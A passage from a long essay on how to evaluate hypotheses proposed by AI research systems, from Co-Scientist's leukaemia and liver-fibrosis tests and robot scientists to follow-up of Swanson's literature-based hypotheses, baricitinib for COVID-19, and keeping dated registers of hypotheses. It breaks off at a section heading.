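The true share is probably near the low end, since most approved drugs treat conditions like high blood pressure and infections and don't kill cells at modest doses. But beating random drugs would be a low standard, because binimetinib is already a cancer drug and oncologists with the same literature might have picked it on their own. A fairer comparison would have been with five drugs that another group of oncologists chose without Co-Scientist.

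### When is a result a hit?

The tests of KIRA6 also show why the pass mark should be set before the experiment. The team tested the drug on four leukaemia cell lines and on TK6, a line of blood cells without leukaemia. They measured the concentration needed to halve the cells' viability. A lower concentration means a more potent drug.

| Cell line | Concentration of KIRA6 (nanomolar) | Potency compared with TK6 |
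|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 | 18 times as potent |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 | 1.3 times |
| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 | – |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 | One fifth |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 | One tenth |

KIRA6 passes easily if it only has to be much more potent against at least one type of leukaemia cell than against the control, but it fails if it has to be so in most of the lines. It was barely selective in NOMO-1, and in two other lines it harmed the control cells at a lower dose than the leukaemia cells. The paper suggests that the drug may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemias such as KG-1a. That idea is reasonable, but it came from these results, so it needs a test on other stem-like cells.

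The choice of cell line may also have contributed to the failures. The paper shows that nanvuranlat and leflunomide, the other two novel candidates, had little effect on MOLM-13, the line where KIRA6 was weakest. A laboratory that had tested KIRA6 only on MOLM-13 might have rejected it too.

The team also tested seven drug combinations. In MOLM-13, most were synergistic, meaning the drugs did more together than their separate effects would predict. In KG-1a the results were mixed, and some drugs weakened each other's effects. Finding good combinations is a strong use for a system like this, because 2,300 drugs form more than 2.6 million pairs, which is more than any laboratory will test. But to judge whether Co-Scientist chose these combinations well, we'd need to know how often random pairs of leukaemia drugs are synergistic in MOLM-13.

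### The liver-fibrosis comparison

The liver-fibrosis test compared Co-Scientist's candidates with two that Gary Peltz chose himself. Co-Scientist proposed proteins that control which genes are active in liver cells, and experts selected three of the top-ranked ones. The laboratory then used organoids, small clumps of human cells that imitate an organ, to test drugs that act on those proteins. Two of Co-Scientist's three candidates reduced scarring, while neither of Peltz's did. The two successful drugs did not poison the cells, and one of them, vorinostat, is already an approved cancer drug.

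Two out of three for Co-Scientist's drugs gives an interval of 21% to 94%, and none out of two for the others gives 0% to 66%. We can't calculate an enrichment, because that would mean dividing by zero. But if two of the five drugs work and the source of the idea makes no difference, both will be among Co-Scientist's three by chance 30% of the time. The comparison was a good idea, but it tested far too few drugs. Peltz is also an author of the Co-Scientist paper, so a larger, blinded repeat in an outside laboratory would be more convincing.

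### Earlier systems that ranked proteins

Laboratories were testing hypotheses from text-mining systems well before language models became useful for generating them. In 2014, researchers at IBM and Baylor College of Medicine described KnIT, a program for finding kinases that act on p53, a protein that helps prevent cancer. Kinases are enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins, which often switches those proteins on or off. KnIT ranked human kinases by how closely the text about them in published papers resembled the text about kinases already known to act on p53.

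The Baylor group reported its laboratory results in 2018. Many of the top-ranked kinases attached phosphate to p53, more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), and the group counted six as likely p53 kinases. It studied one of them, NEK2, in detail and found that it inhibits p53 in cells. Testing whether a ranking does better than chance is more informative than testing a few favourites. However, a kinase in a test tube can often attach phosphate to a protein it would never encounter in a living cell, so the work on NEK2 took longer but was more informative.

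Nadine Bakkar and colleagues (2018) used IBM's Watson to rank proteins in a similar way for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The human genome encodes at least 1,500 RNA-binding proteins, and mutations in 11 of them were already known to cause inherited forms of ALS. Watson ranked the others by how closely the text about them resembled the text about those 11. The researchers then examined the top ten in tissue from people with and without ALS. Five that nobody had previously linked to the disease were significantly altered in the ALS tissue.

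Bakkar's team tested the top ten proteins in order, so the result reflects the ranking rather than somebody's selection from it. Five of the ten passed, which gives a 95% interval of 24% to 76% for the success rate. The test's main weakness is that a protein passed if it was altered in ALS. Dying nerve cells change in many ways, so a protein can be altered without helping to cause the disease. How much the ranking improved on chance depends on how many of ten random RNA-binding proteins would also be altered.

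### Robots that choose their own experiments

No human chose which hypotheses Adam, the yeast robot, would test. King's team reported in 2009 that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about which genes carry the instructions for 13 enzymes. Biologists knew that yeast had these enzymes but not which genes were responsible. Adam grew yeast strains that each lacked one gene and checked whether adding particular nutrients changed their growth as the hypothesis predicted. Twelve of the 20 hypotheses passed at the 5% level, a hit rate of 60% with an interval of 39% to 78%. If all 20 had been false, about one would have been expected to pass by chance.

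People confirmed some of Adam's conclusions with their own experiments. They also found strong evidence for six of the hypotheses in earlier papers, but this evidence was missing from the robot's database. These six hypotheses were correct but not new, much like the ones Kostoff found among the discoveries of LBD programs.

King's second robot, Eve, looked for drugs. King describes its work as less about explicit hypotheses than Adam's and more about searching efficiently. Eve tested some compounds, used the results to predict which others were likely to work, and tested those next. *Genesis* (2024) reports that in an economic model this method outperformed standard screening, in which a laboratory tests every compound. This comparison is similar to enrichment, but it also counts the cost of each hit. Eve's most significant finding was that triclosan, an antimicrobial once common in toothpaste,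 blocks an enzyme that malaria parasites need, including versions of the enzyme that resist existing drugs.

A team at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, also led by King, has since combined the robots with language models and automated reasoning. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, describes a system that picks questions about yeast, recommends experiments and revises its ideas based on the results. Among other things, it found that glutamate, a common amino acid, strengthens the effect of spermine in slowing yeast growth. Adam also worked on yeast, so the two systems' hit rates would be worth comparing, but Wik doesn't report how many of the new system's hypotheses failed.

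### Robin's second round

FutureHouse's Robin also used its first results to suggest more drugs, although people did the laboratory work. For dry macular degeneration, it proposed helping the cells behind the retina clear away debris, which they do less well in this disease. Researchers tested the first drugs it suggested, and one that blocks an enzyme called ROCK increased the clearing. Robin then suggested a second set, in which ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that blocks the same enzyme, worked best.

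Using first-round results to choose the second round's candidates is good science, but it makes the hit rate harder to interpret. Once one ROCK inhibitor has worked, others are likely to work too, so a high hit rate in the second round partly counts the same success twice. Readers can judge the quality of Robin's ideas better from the first round alone. To judge how well Robin learns from results, they could compare its second set of candidates with a set that a biologist proposed from the same data.

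*General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) reports that Finch, the Robin agent that analyses laboratory data, still needed prompts written by experts to give reliable results. Finch's work includes gating, or deciding which cells in a sample to count, and analysts can reach different answers depending on where they draw the boundary. Since Robin also proposed the drugs, Finch should receive the samples under code names, as a human analyst would.

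### Anthropic's enzyme system

The most publicised finding of this kind in 2026 came from Anthropic. In September, its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that the company's agents had found an unknown arrangement of genes in phages, working "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The arrangement consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene beside it and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats look a little like those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

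*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports the numbers from Anthropic's preprint. The agents searched for 21.5 hours, collected about 200,000 groups of these enzymes, scored 3,564 possible families of partner genes and sent 19 reports to people for review. One agent found the CRISPR-like system outside the main search, when it noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA. Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. They have not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those RNAs.

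The experiment therefore supports one part of the hypothesis, that the repeats are in use. The more interesting part, that the three pieces work together to do something new, is still untested. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and that Claude seems to have been the first to connect it with the repeats and the partner gene. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the connection "genuinely intriguing".

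Other biologists were annoyed, and *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (O'Donnell, 2026) quotes a widely shared post by one who argued that finding a cluster of odd genes and repeats is often the easy part. That seems right, and it is a fair objection to the word "discovery". But reducing thousands of candidates to 19 is very useful if the 19 are better than most of those left out. One success chosen from the 19 doesn't show whether they are, but Anthropic could find out by putting all 19 through the same first experiments, along with 19 that the agents had scored but not selected.

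### Comparing the results

The table collects the cases that have a count of both tests and passes.

| Case | Who chose what to test | Passed | 95% interval | What a pass meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | The robot | 12 of 20 | 39–78% | Yeast grew differently, as predicted |
| Watson | Top ten of the ranking | 5 of 10 | 24–76% | The protein was altered in patients' tissue |
| Co-Scientist, first leukaemia test | Oncologists, from 30 | 3 of 5 | 23–88% | Fewer leukaemia cells survived |
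| Co-Scientist, novel leukaemia drugs | Experts, from a ranked list | 1 of 3 | 6–79% | Fewer leukaemia cells survived |
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | Experts, from a ranked list | 2 of 3 | 21–94% | Less scarring in organoids |

The hit rates of Adam and Co-Scientist can't show whether AI scientists improved in the 17 years between them. Both are 60%, but Adam was answering narrow questions about a very well-studied organism, while Co-Scientist was looking for cancer drugs. The intervals around all five hit rates also overlap widely. The older studies are better designed because the machine or its ranking determined what people tested, so the hit rate measures the machine's performance.

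### Testing hundreds of candidates at once

Small samples are less of a problem when each test is quick. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described small proteins meant to bind to chosen spots on five target proteins. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, a specialised model supplied the amino-acid sequences, and other specialised models chose which designs to test. The company Onava made 322 of them, and 35 bound to their targets. The hit rate of 10.9% is much lower than Co-Scientist's 60%, but it is a much more precise estimate, with an interval of 8% to 15%.

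The 11% hit rate is still an average over very different targets. *GPT designs proteins, 35 show binding signals* (Luo, 2026) reports 18 hits for IL-17A, a protein involved in inflammation, then eight, five and three for three other targets, and one for TrkA, a receptor on nerve cells. If OpenAI had divided the designs equally among the targets, the hit rates would range from about 28% to under 2%. Someone with a new target should expect a hit rate somewhere in that range rather than 11%.

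In a second set of experiments, GPT-6.2 designed only new amino-acid sequences for existing binding proteins. Luo reports that 85% of these worked for one target, 62% for another and 14% for a third. The same model's hit rate can therefore be 2% or 85% depending on the task, which is a good reason to be suspicious of any single figure in an announcement.

For comparison, Ifeng's *OpenAI says GPT-6 can design protein structures independently* (2026) cites RFdiffusion, a specialised design model whose original paper reported a hit rate of 19%. Dividing 10.9 by 19 gives an enrichment of 0.57, which suggests that the general-purpose model is about half as good, although the 19% came from a separate study, and a different choice of targets or a stricter definition of binding could account for the whole gap. In a fair test, both models would design proteins for the same five targets, and one laboratory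 would test them together under code names. At these rates, about 300 designs from each model, a feasible number, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because specialised models chose the sequences and filtered the designs, the test should also include GPT-6.2's shapes without the filtering.

The test is quick because it checks only whether the proteins bind to their targets. Luo notes that researchers have yet to establish whether the proteins bind exclusively to those targets, remain stable, have the intended biological effect, or are safe.

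### What a cell-culture result leaves open

Binimetinib was the most potent of Co-Scientist's first five drugs. It halved the viability of three of the four leukaemia lines at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar, while control cells required far higher concentrations for the same effect. But a small trial had already found that it had limited efficacy by itself in patients whose leukaemia had resisted other treatment. Co-Scientist proposed using it earlier, in patients who had not yet had chemotherapy. It may work better then, but the cell test couldn't have shown whether it does, because it involved no patients.

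A drug that works in a dish may still fail in a patient. It may never reach the necessary concentration in the blood, or it may harm other organs before it does. Cerivastatin, another of the three hits, is a cholesterol drug that its maker withdrew in 2001 after it caused fatal muscle damage. In bone marrow, neighbouring cells can also protect leukaemia cells, and the cells in a laboratory line have adapted over decades to growing in plastic. The Co-Scientist paper lists many of these problems and calls the experiments a viability check.

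A failure in cells can also be misleading. Pravastatin blocks the same enzyme as cerivastatin but has trouble entering most cells outside the liver, so its failure is only weak evidence that blocking the enzyme doesn't harm leukaemia cells. Leflunomide becomes active only after the body converts it to another substance, mostly in the gut wall and liver, which are absent from a dish of leukaemia cells. Before recording a hypothesis as false, the laboratory should check that the drug entered the cells in its active form.

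None of these tests establishes the mechanism either. To test whether KIRA6 kills leukaemia cells by blocking its intended target, a protein called IRE1α, researchers could disable the gene for that protein. If the drug killed the altered cells just as easily, it would have to be working some other way.

### Faster laboratories

Automated laboratories help most with the problem of small samples. A robot that tests hundreds of drugs a week can include random and low-ranked ones at little extra cost, and it tests them all the same way. Zitnik says that the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal, and proposes that AI systems keep a record linking every result to the hypothesis that led to it. Researchers could then calculate hit rates for whole lists instead of relying on a few well-known successes.

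But faster cell tests also produce more candidates for animal studies, which remain slow. Suppose an automated laboratory tests 1,000 drugs a month, of which 20 would work in animals. Its cell test passes 80% of those 20 and 10% of the rest, so 16 good drugs and 98 bad ones go forward. If the animal laboratory can test ten drugs a month, it will need more than 11 months to test one month's output, and only about one in seven of the drugs it tests will work.

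A second cell test with the same accuracy would cut the 114 drugs to about 23, of which 13 would be good, if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. The second test should therefore use organoids, cells taken directly from patients, or another different model, because a drug that works only in the original cell line would pass again if the same cells were used. Even then, the animal laboratory would receive more than two months of work every month, and somebody would have to choose which of the 23 drugs to test first.

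## Following hypotheses until the answer arrives

A laboratory that picks one of those 23 drugs to test first may wait decades to learn whether it chose well. The hypotheses of Don Swanson and Neil Smalheiser are the best example of what can happen in the meantime, because the oldest is now 40 years old. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) listed seven, and the pair published another, on schizophrenia, in 1998. Developers still test their systems on most of these hypotheses, often without mentioning what later medical research found about them.

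### Fish oil and Raynaud's

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College ran the first controlled trial of fish oil for Raynaud's. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson dates their first report to April 1988, about two years after his own paper. The full results appeared in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989).

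The team randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules of either fish oil or olive oil a day, without telling them which. At intervals over 12 weeks, they put the patients' hands in water as cold as 10°C and timed how long it took for blood to stop flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31 to 47 minutes after six weeks.

The benefit appeared only in primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own. Patients with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease such as scleroderma and is usually more serious, did not improve. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack in five of 11 who took fish oil and one of nine who took olive oil. The paper reports a p-value of 0.05 for this difference, but Fisher's exact test, which suits groups this small, gives 0.16. The trial also relied on finger measurements taken in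 a laboratory, which are only a proxy for how many attacks people have in winter.

In his letter, Swanson reasonably described the trial as support for his method. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* says that medical experiments "verified" the hypothesis, which is too strong a word for one small trial that helped one group of patients.

Later work has added little. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) found three trials of essential fatty acids, and no significant benefit from any supplement it examined. It also rated most of the trials it reviewed as poor quality. *Cold responses and hormonal echoes*, a 2025 review, still cites DiGiacomo's trial as its evidence for fish oil. Nobody seems to have run the larger trial that could settle the question. Other treatments have similar problems. *Rethinking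 Strategies for a Pharmaceutical Approach to Pain* (2025) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved any therapy for Raynaud's, and that researchers have struggled to design good trials.

The Albany team might well have run its trial even if Swanson had never written his paper. The team said it chose fish oil because it helps blood vessels cope when tissue is short of blood, while Swanson had emphasised thinner blood. Kremer had already tested fish oil in rheumatoid arthritis. *Evening primrose oil (Efamol) in the treatment of Raynaud's phenomenon* (Belch, Shaw and colleagues, 1985) had also described a trial of a different fatty-acid oil in 21 patients.

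This matters a great deal for judging whether Swanson's hypothesis was useful, because if the trial would have happened anyway, the hypothesis did not bring the answer any closer. It doesn't weaken the trial as a test of whether he was right. If anything, a trial by people with no stake in his hypothesis is better evidence.

### Magnesium and migraine

Swanson's second hypothesis, from 1988, seemed to do even better. Eugene Garfield's essay *Linking literatures* (1994) reported that at least eight groups had published confirming evidence, and in 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser put the number at more than 12. But some of these groups had only found low magnesium in people with migraine, which doesn't show that taking magnesium helps. Failed trials also don't lower a count of confirmations.

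*Magnesium and Migraine* (Dominguez, Veronese and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight randomised trials of oral magnesium for preventing migraine and counted seven as at least partly favourable.

| Year | Patients | Form of magnesium | Compared with placebo? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 20 women | Pyrrolidone carboxylate | Yes | Less pain |
| 1996 | 81 | Citrate | Yes | Attacks fell 42%, against 16% on placebo |
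| 1996 | 69 | Aspartate | Yes | No benefit |
| 2003 | 118 children | Oxide | Yes | Inconclusive: headaches fell, but the trends in the two groups did not differ significantly |
| 2008 | 40 | Citrate | Yes | Fewer and milder attacks |
| 2012 | 133 | Oxide | No | Improved, as did patients on another supplement |
| 2021 | 63 | Oxide | No | Improved about as much as on valproate, a standard drug |
| 2021 | 222 | Oxide | No | Improved, with or without valproate |

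Only three of the seven favourable trials found magnesium clearly better than a placebo. Three others had no placebo group, which makes them weak evidence, because people tend to join migraine trials when their headaches are bad, and many would improve anyway. In the 1996 trial of magnesium aspartate, 29% of the patients on placebo met the trial's standard for a good response, about the same share as on magnesium.

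Dominguez and colleagues suggest that this trial failed because the body absorbed the aspartate poorly, since nearly half the patients who took it had diarrhoea. They could be right, but in the same review they list aspartate among the organic salts, which they describe as better absorbed than magnesium oxide. If poor absorption explained the failure, it would be odd that the oxide trials look favourable. A record written in 1988 that named the salt and the dose would have made such explanations harder to offer afterwards.

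Other reviewers are more cautious. Puledda and Shields (2018), in *Non-Pharmacological Approaches for Migraine*, call the evidence for prevention limited. They include a German trial, missing from the table, in which 43 patients took magnesium and a placebo in turn. Attacks fell significantly only in those who took the placebo first. The effect of magnesium may have lasted into the placebo period in those who took magnesium first, but the result is hard to interpret. The 2008 trial gave magnesium to 30 patients and a placebo to only ten. The guideline for US veterans and military personnel, in Guideline Central's *Management of Headache*, suggests oral magnesium but grades the recommendation "Weak for".

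After 38 years, the best short verdict is "possibly effective". In August 2026, Peng, Zhou and colleagues were still examining in *Nutritional supplements for migraine prevention* whether trials had produced enough evidence on supplements of this kind to draw conclusions.

### Estrogen, indomethacin and phospholipase A2

The estrogen hypothesis shows how a verdict can reverse. By the mid-1990s, several studies had found less Alzheimer's disease among women who took estrogen after menopause. Swanson and Smalheiser proposed explanations for this benefit, chiefly that estrogen acts as an antioxidant, but did not predict the benefit itself. A reviewer in 1999 would have found more studies with similar findings.

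The Women's Health Initiative Memory Study then tested the benefit itself. It randomly assigned 4,532 women aged 65 or over to a placebo or to estrogen with progestin, another hormone. After about four years, 40 women on hormones had probable dementia, compared with 21 on placebo. The team published this result in 2003, and in 2004 reported a second trial, of estrogen alone in 2,947 women who had had a hysterectomy. In that trial, 28 women on estrogen had probable dementia, compared with 19 on placebo. This difference could be due to chance, but it gave no sign that estrogen protected against dementia.

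The earlier studies had probably been misleading because women who chose to take hormones tended to be healthier and better educated. Some researchers think estrogen might still help if women start it around menopause, and these trials can't rule that out. The trials also didn't test whether estrogen acts as an antioxidant in the brain, but they found no benefit in women over 65 that such an effect would explain, which removed much of the reason to study it.

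A 1993 trial had suggested that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, might slow Alzheimer's, but only 28 patients completed it. Swanson and Smalheiser warned that the drug might also worsen patients' thinking by interfering with acetylcholine, a chemical that nerve cells use to communicate. In 2008 a Dutch team led by Daniëlle de Jong reported a year-long trial with 51 patients. Scores on a test of thinking worsened less on indomethacin (7.8 points) than on placebo (9.3 points), the opposite of what the warning implied, but the trial was too small to rule out either a benefit or some harm. A much larger prevention trial, ADAPT, used naproxen and celecoxib instead, so it could not settle whether the hypothesis about indomethacin was right.

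The schizophrenia hypothesis concerned calcium-independent phospholipase A2, an enzyme that breaks down fats in cell membranes. A Toronto group had reported in 1997 that the enzyme was unusually active in patients' blood, and Smalheiser and Swanson suggested oxidative stress as a possible reason. In 1999 the same Toronto group found raised activity in one region of patients' brains after death. A German group reported in 2005 that activity was raised in people having their first episode but not in those who had been ill for years. These studies support a link with the disease, at least in its early stages. They don't show that oxidative stress raises the enzyme's activity or that the enzyme helps to cause schizophrenia. No drug that blocks the enzyme seems to have been tested in a trial.

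The table adds the other three hypotheses. The lag runs to the first substantial test, which is often long before anyone has an answer.

| Hypothesis | Year | First substantial test afterwards | Lag | Verdict now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish oil relieves Raynaud's | 1986 | Controlled trial, 1988 | 2 years | Partly supported, in primary disease only |
| Lack of magnesium contributes to migraine | 1988 | Prevention trial, 1991 | 3 years | Magnesium possibly effective |
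| Arginine by mouth raises somatomedin C | 1990 | Two-week trial in people over 65, 1995 | 5 years | Supported by a small trial |
| Magnesium intake affects neurologic disease | 1994 | Trial of infusions after a stroke, 2004 | 10 years | No benefit in stroke, unsettled in Alzheimer's |
| Indomethacin worsens thinking in Alzheimer's | 1996 | Year-long trial, 2008 | 12 years | Inconclusive |
| Estrogen protects against Alzheimer's as an antioxidant | 1996 | Large prevention trial, 2003 | 7 years | Protection refuted in women over 65, mechanism unsettled |
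| Phospholipases help to regulate sleep | 1996 | No direct test known | – | Never tested |
| Oxidative stress raises phospholipase A2 in schizophrenia | 1998 | Study of brain tissue, 1999 | 1 year | Enzyme raised in some patients, cause untested |

Four of the eight hypotheses have succeeded if any favourable result counts as success, but none has if success requires a large and clearly positive trial.

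The wording of a hypothesis affects its chance of getting a clear verdict. The arginine hypothesis predicted a change in one substance in the blood, which researchers could measure within two weeks. The hypothesis on magnesium and neurologic disease was only that the possible effect of magnesium "merits investigation", which no result could refute. Two large trials have found that magnesium infusions soon after a stroke don't reduce disability, but a defender of the hypothesis could say it was about diet. *The Role of Magnesium in Depression, Migraine, Alzheimer's Disease, and Cognitive Health* (Varga, Lehoczki and colleagues, 2025) describes the clinical results for Alzheimer's as conflicting.

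A hypothesis can also go untested even when the test would be easy. Swanson and Smalheiser suggested several straightforward experiments on phospholipases and sleep, but other researchers had no particular reason to run them.

### Baricitinib and COVID-19

The answer came much faster for baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. In early February 2020, Peter Richardson and colleagues, most of them at the London company BenevolentAI, proposed it as a treatment for COVID-19 in a letter to *The Lancet*. They had used the company's knowledge graph to search for approved drugs that block AAK1, a protein that helps viruses enter cells. Baricitinib stood out because it seemed likely to block AAK1 at an ordinary dose. It also reduces inflammation, which is why doctors already prescribed it for arthritis.

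The first large trial, ACTT-2, began that May and published its results in December, ten months after the letter. Later trials were larger or had more deaths to compare.

| Trial | Patients in hospital | Deaths within 28 days, baricitinib | Deaths within 28 days, comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 (2020) | 1,033 | 5.1% | 7.8% | Recovery in 7 days instead of 8; difference in deaths could be chance |
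| COV-BARRIER (2021) | 1,525 | 8.1% | 13.1% | Missed its main goal, preventing worse illness, but fewer patients died |
| RECOVERY (2022) | 8,156 | 12% | 14% | Fewer patients died |

The three trials together leave little doubt that baricitinib saves lives, although a reader who looked only at the main goal of COV-BARRIER would have recorded a failure. How the drug works is less clear. Steroids and other drugs that calm the immune system also reduce deaths from severe COVID-19, so baricitinib may work mainly by reducing inflammation and hardly at all by keeping the virus out of cells. If so, the AI-assisted search identified an effective drug but was partly wrong about why it would work.

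The answer came quickly partly because baricitinib was already on the market, so its makers could supply it and doctors knew its risks. Patients also either recovered or died within weeks, and hospitals had thousands of them. Governments were paying for large trials that could quickly add a new drug. Almost none of this is true for a new compound against a disease that progresses slowly, however good the AI system that proposes it.

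Baricitinib is the success that people remember, but many groups published computer-generated lists of possible COVID-19 drugs in 2020, and most of those drugs either failed or never reached a large trial. BenevolentAI's own record is also mixed. Its experimental eczema drug, BEN-2293, failed to reduce itching or inflammation in a mid-stage trial in 2023. Somebody has to follow every drug on a list to learn how often such systems are right.

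### Keeping a cohort

Medical researchers often follow a cohort, a group of people whom they enrol at the start and keep track of whatever happens to them. A laboratory, funder or journal can do the same with hypotheses:

1. Register every hypothesis on the day it arrives, including those that nobody intends to pursue, along with each score or rating it received.
2. Record whether somebody pursued it, and why or why not.
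3. Set review dates in advance, for example after one, three, five, ten and 20 years. On each date, someone who hasn't seen the ratings searches for new papers and trials, including tests by people who never heard of the hypothesis.
4. Give each part of the hypothesis its own verdict from a fixed list: supported, partly supported, refuted, tested but inconclusive, or never tested.
5. Keep the old verdicts, with their dates, when a new one replaces them.

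The search has to allow for changing names. Researchers now call somatomedin C "insulin-like growth factor 1", and a reviewer who used only the old name could easily miss the 1995 arginine trial. With a separate verdict for each part of a hypothesis, the register could record that baricitinib works while the proposed mechanism remains in doubt. Dated verdicts would show that estrogen looked promising until 2003, so that people could check which proxies had misled them.

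Most of this work takes little time. If a review takes an hour, reviewing each of 200 hypotheses five times over 20 years will take 1,000 hours, or about 50 hours a year. It is harder to find an institution that will still be doing the reviews in year 20. A public register would be safer than a laboratory's own files, since laboratories close and people move.

The register needs to record "refuted" and "never tested" separately because combining them can greatly change the estimated success rate. Suppose that after ten years, trials have supported 12 of 100 hypotheses and refuted 18, and nobody has tested the other 70. The success rate among those tested is 40%, but counting the untested ones as failures would lower it to 12%. The share that is really true could be anything from 12% to 82%, depending on how many of the 70 are true.

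The 40% is also a poor guide to the 70 untested hypotheses, because nobody chose the tested ones at random. As Bekhuis puts it, developers have to wait for researchers "who happen to find the results interesting". Early results can be misleading too, because researchers tend to publish positive results sooner than negative ones. A cohort's success rate may therefore be lower after ten years than after two.

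### Why the rejected ones matter

Following only the hypotheses that somebody pursued can make a useful proxy look useless or even harmful. Suppose a panel gives 100 hypotheses a high rating and another 100 a low rating. If 30 of the high-rated hypotheses and 10 of the low-rated ones are true, a high-rated hypothesis is three times as likely to be true as a low-rated one.

The laboratory can pursue 50 hypotheses. It picks 40 at random from those with high ratings. The other ten have low ratings, and it picks them only because each had a striking result in a small pilot experiment.

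| | High rating | Low rating |
|---|---|---|
| All hypotheses | 100 | 100 |
| True | 30 (30%) | 10 (10%) |
| Pursued | 40 | 10 |
| Pursued and true | 12 (30%) | 4 (40%) |

The panel was right, but if the laboratory looks only at the hypotheses it pursued, the low-rated ones seem to do better than the high-rated ones, and it may decide to stop asking the panel. The laboratory pursued a low-rated hypothesis only when there was strong evidence of another kind for it, so the ten low-rated hypotheses it pursued were far better than the 90 it did not.

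The laboratory can correct this by testing some of the rejected hypotheses at random. If it tests 30 of the 90 and finds that two are true, it can estimate that about six of the 90 are. Adding the four true ones it already knows about gives ten of 100, the correct figure. With only 30 tests, the estimate could be anywhere from about 6% to 23%, but that is still enough to suggest that low-rated hypotheses are not better than high-rated ones.

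When random tests cost too much, the laboratory can at least track other researchers' tests of the hypotheses it rejected. These tests are less reliable, because other researchers choose what to test for their own reasons. But the laboratory should know if three of its rejected hypotheses lead to successful treatments elsewhere.

### How well early evidence has predicted late success

Drug companies have the longest record of testing hypotheses in stages. The American biotechnology trade group BIO and two data firms calculated how often drugs moved from one stage to the next between 2011 and 2020.

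| Stage | Share that moved on |
|---|---|
| Phase I (mainly safety, in a few dozen people) | 52% |
| Phase II (first real test of benefit in patients) | 29% |
| Phase III (large trials) | 58% |
| Review by the regulator | 91% |

Multiplying these gives a 7.9% chance that a drug entering human trials will reach the market. All these drugs had looked good in cells, and nearly all in animals, so even a hypothesis with good laboratory evidence usually fails in people. The figures include drugs that companies dropped for business reasons. A register should count those as untested rather than refuted.

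Animal studies show how much the answer depends on which hypotheses people follow. In 2024, Benjamin Ineichen and colleagues published an analysis of reviews covering 367 treatments tested in animals. Only 5% of the treatments eventually won approval for people, yet where a treatment had results from both animals and people, positive findings agreed 86% of the time. The 86% figure may overstate how well animal studies predict human results, because it leaves out treatments that never reached human studies and depends on published results, which tend to be favourable. Early human studies are also often positive when later trials are not.

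Genetic support is one of the better proxies. A drug target has genetic support when natural variants in its gene are associated with a higher or lower risk of the disease. For example, people born with a broken copy of the gene PCSK9 have low cholesterol and fewer heart attacks, and drugs that block the PCSK9 protein have the same effects. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues compared thousands of drug programmes and found that those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to the market. The advantage was larger when researchers could be confident which gene was responsible.

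About 7% of the target-disease pairs in that study had genetic support. Combined with the industry's average success rate of 7.9%, this implies that roughly 18% of drugs with genetic support succeed, compared with 7% of those without it. That is a large improvement for a check that takes an afternoon in a public database, but about four in five of the supported drugs would still fail. The check also works only for hypotheses with a clear genetic target, so it would be little help with fish oil. The estimate comes from drugs that companies chose to develop, so it may not hold for the ideas they turned down.

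In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues published the best-known count of trial results for drugs that AI systems helped to discover. By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 such drugs had succeeded in Phase I and four of ten in Phase II. The 95% interval for the Phase I success rate is 69% to 96%, well above the industry's 52%. For Phase II it is 17% to 69%, which easily includes the industry's 29%.

These results suggest that AI is good at designing molecules that people can take safely. They are much weaker evidence that AI picks the right biological idea, which is mainly what Phase II tests. Many of the drugs also act on targets that people had already chosen. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug designed with heavy use of computation, succeeded in Phase III trials in 2025, but an approved psoriasis drug already blocked its target, the protein TYK2.

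Rentosertib matches the hypotheses in this record more closely, because Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target as well as design the drug. In 2025 the company reported a 12-week trial in 71 people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 people, and the trial was mainly meant to check safety.

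The American company Recursion found the drug REC-994 by using AI to analyse images of treated cells, and tested it in people with malformed blood vessels in the brain. After a year, the lesions appeared on scans to be shrinking in patients on the higher dose. Recursion kept following the patients, but the later results did not confirm the trend, and it stopped developing the drug in May 2025.

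## Deciding what to act on before the answer arrives

Recursion could wait for more scans before deciding about REC-994 because its trial was already running. Most decisions about AI hypotheses come earlier, when a laboratory has no trial, only a few proxies that may disagree. The laboratory has to combine these proxies into a probability that the hypothesis is true, then decide whether it is high enough to justify the next step.

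This section uses one invented example throughout. An AI system proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true. A laboratory has a quick test that passes 80% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones.

### Combining two tests

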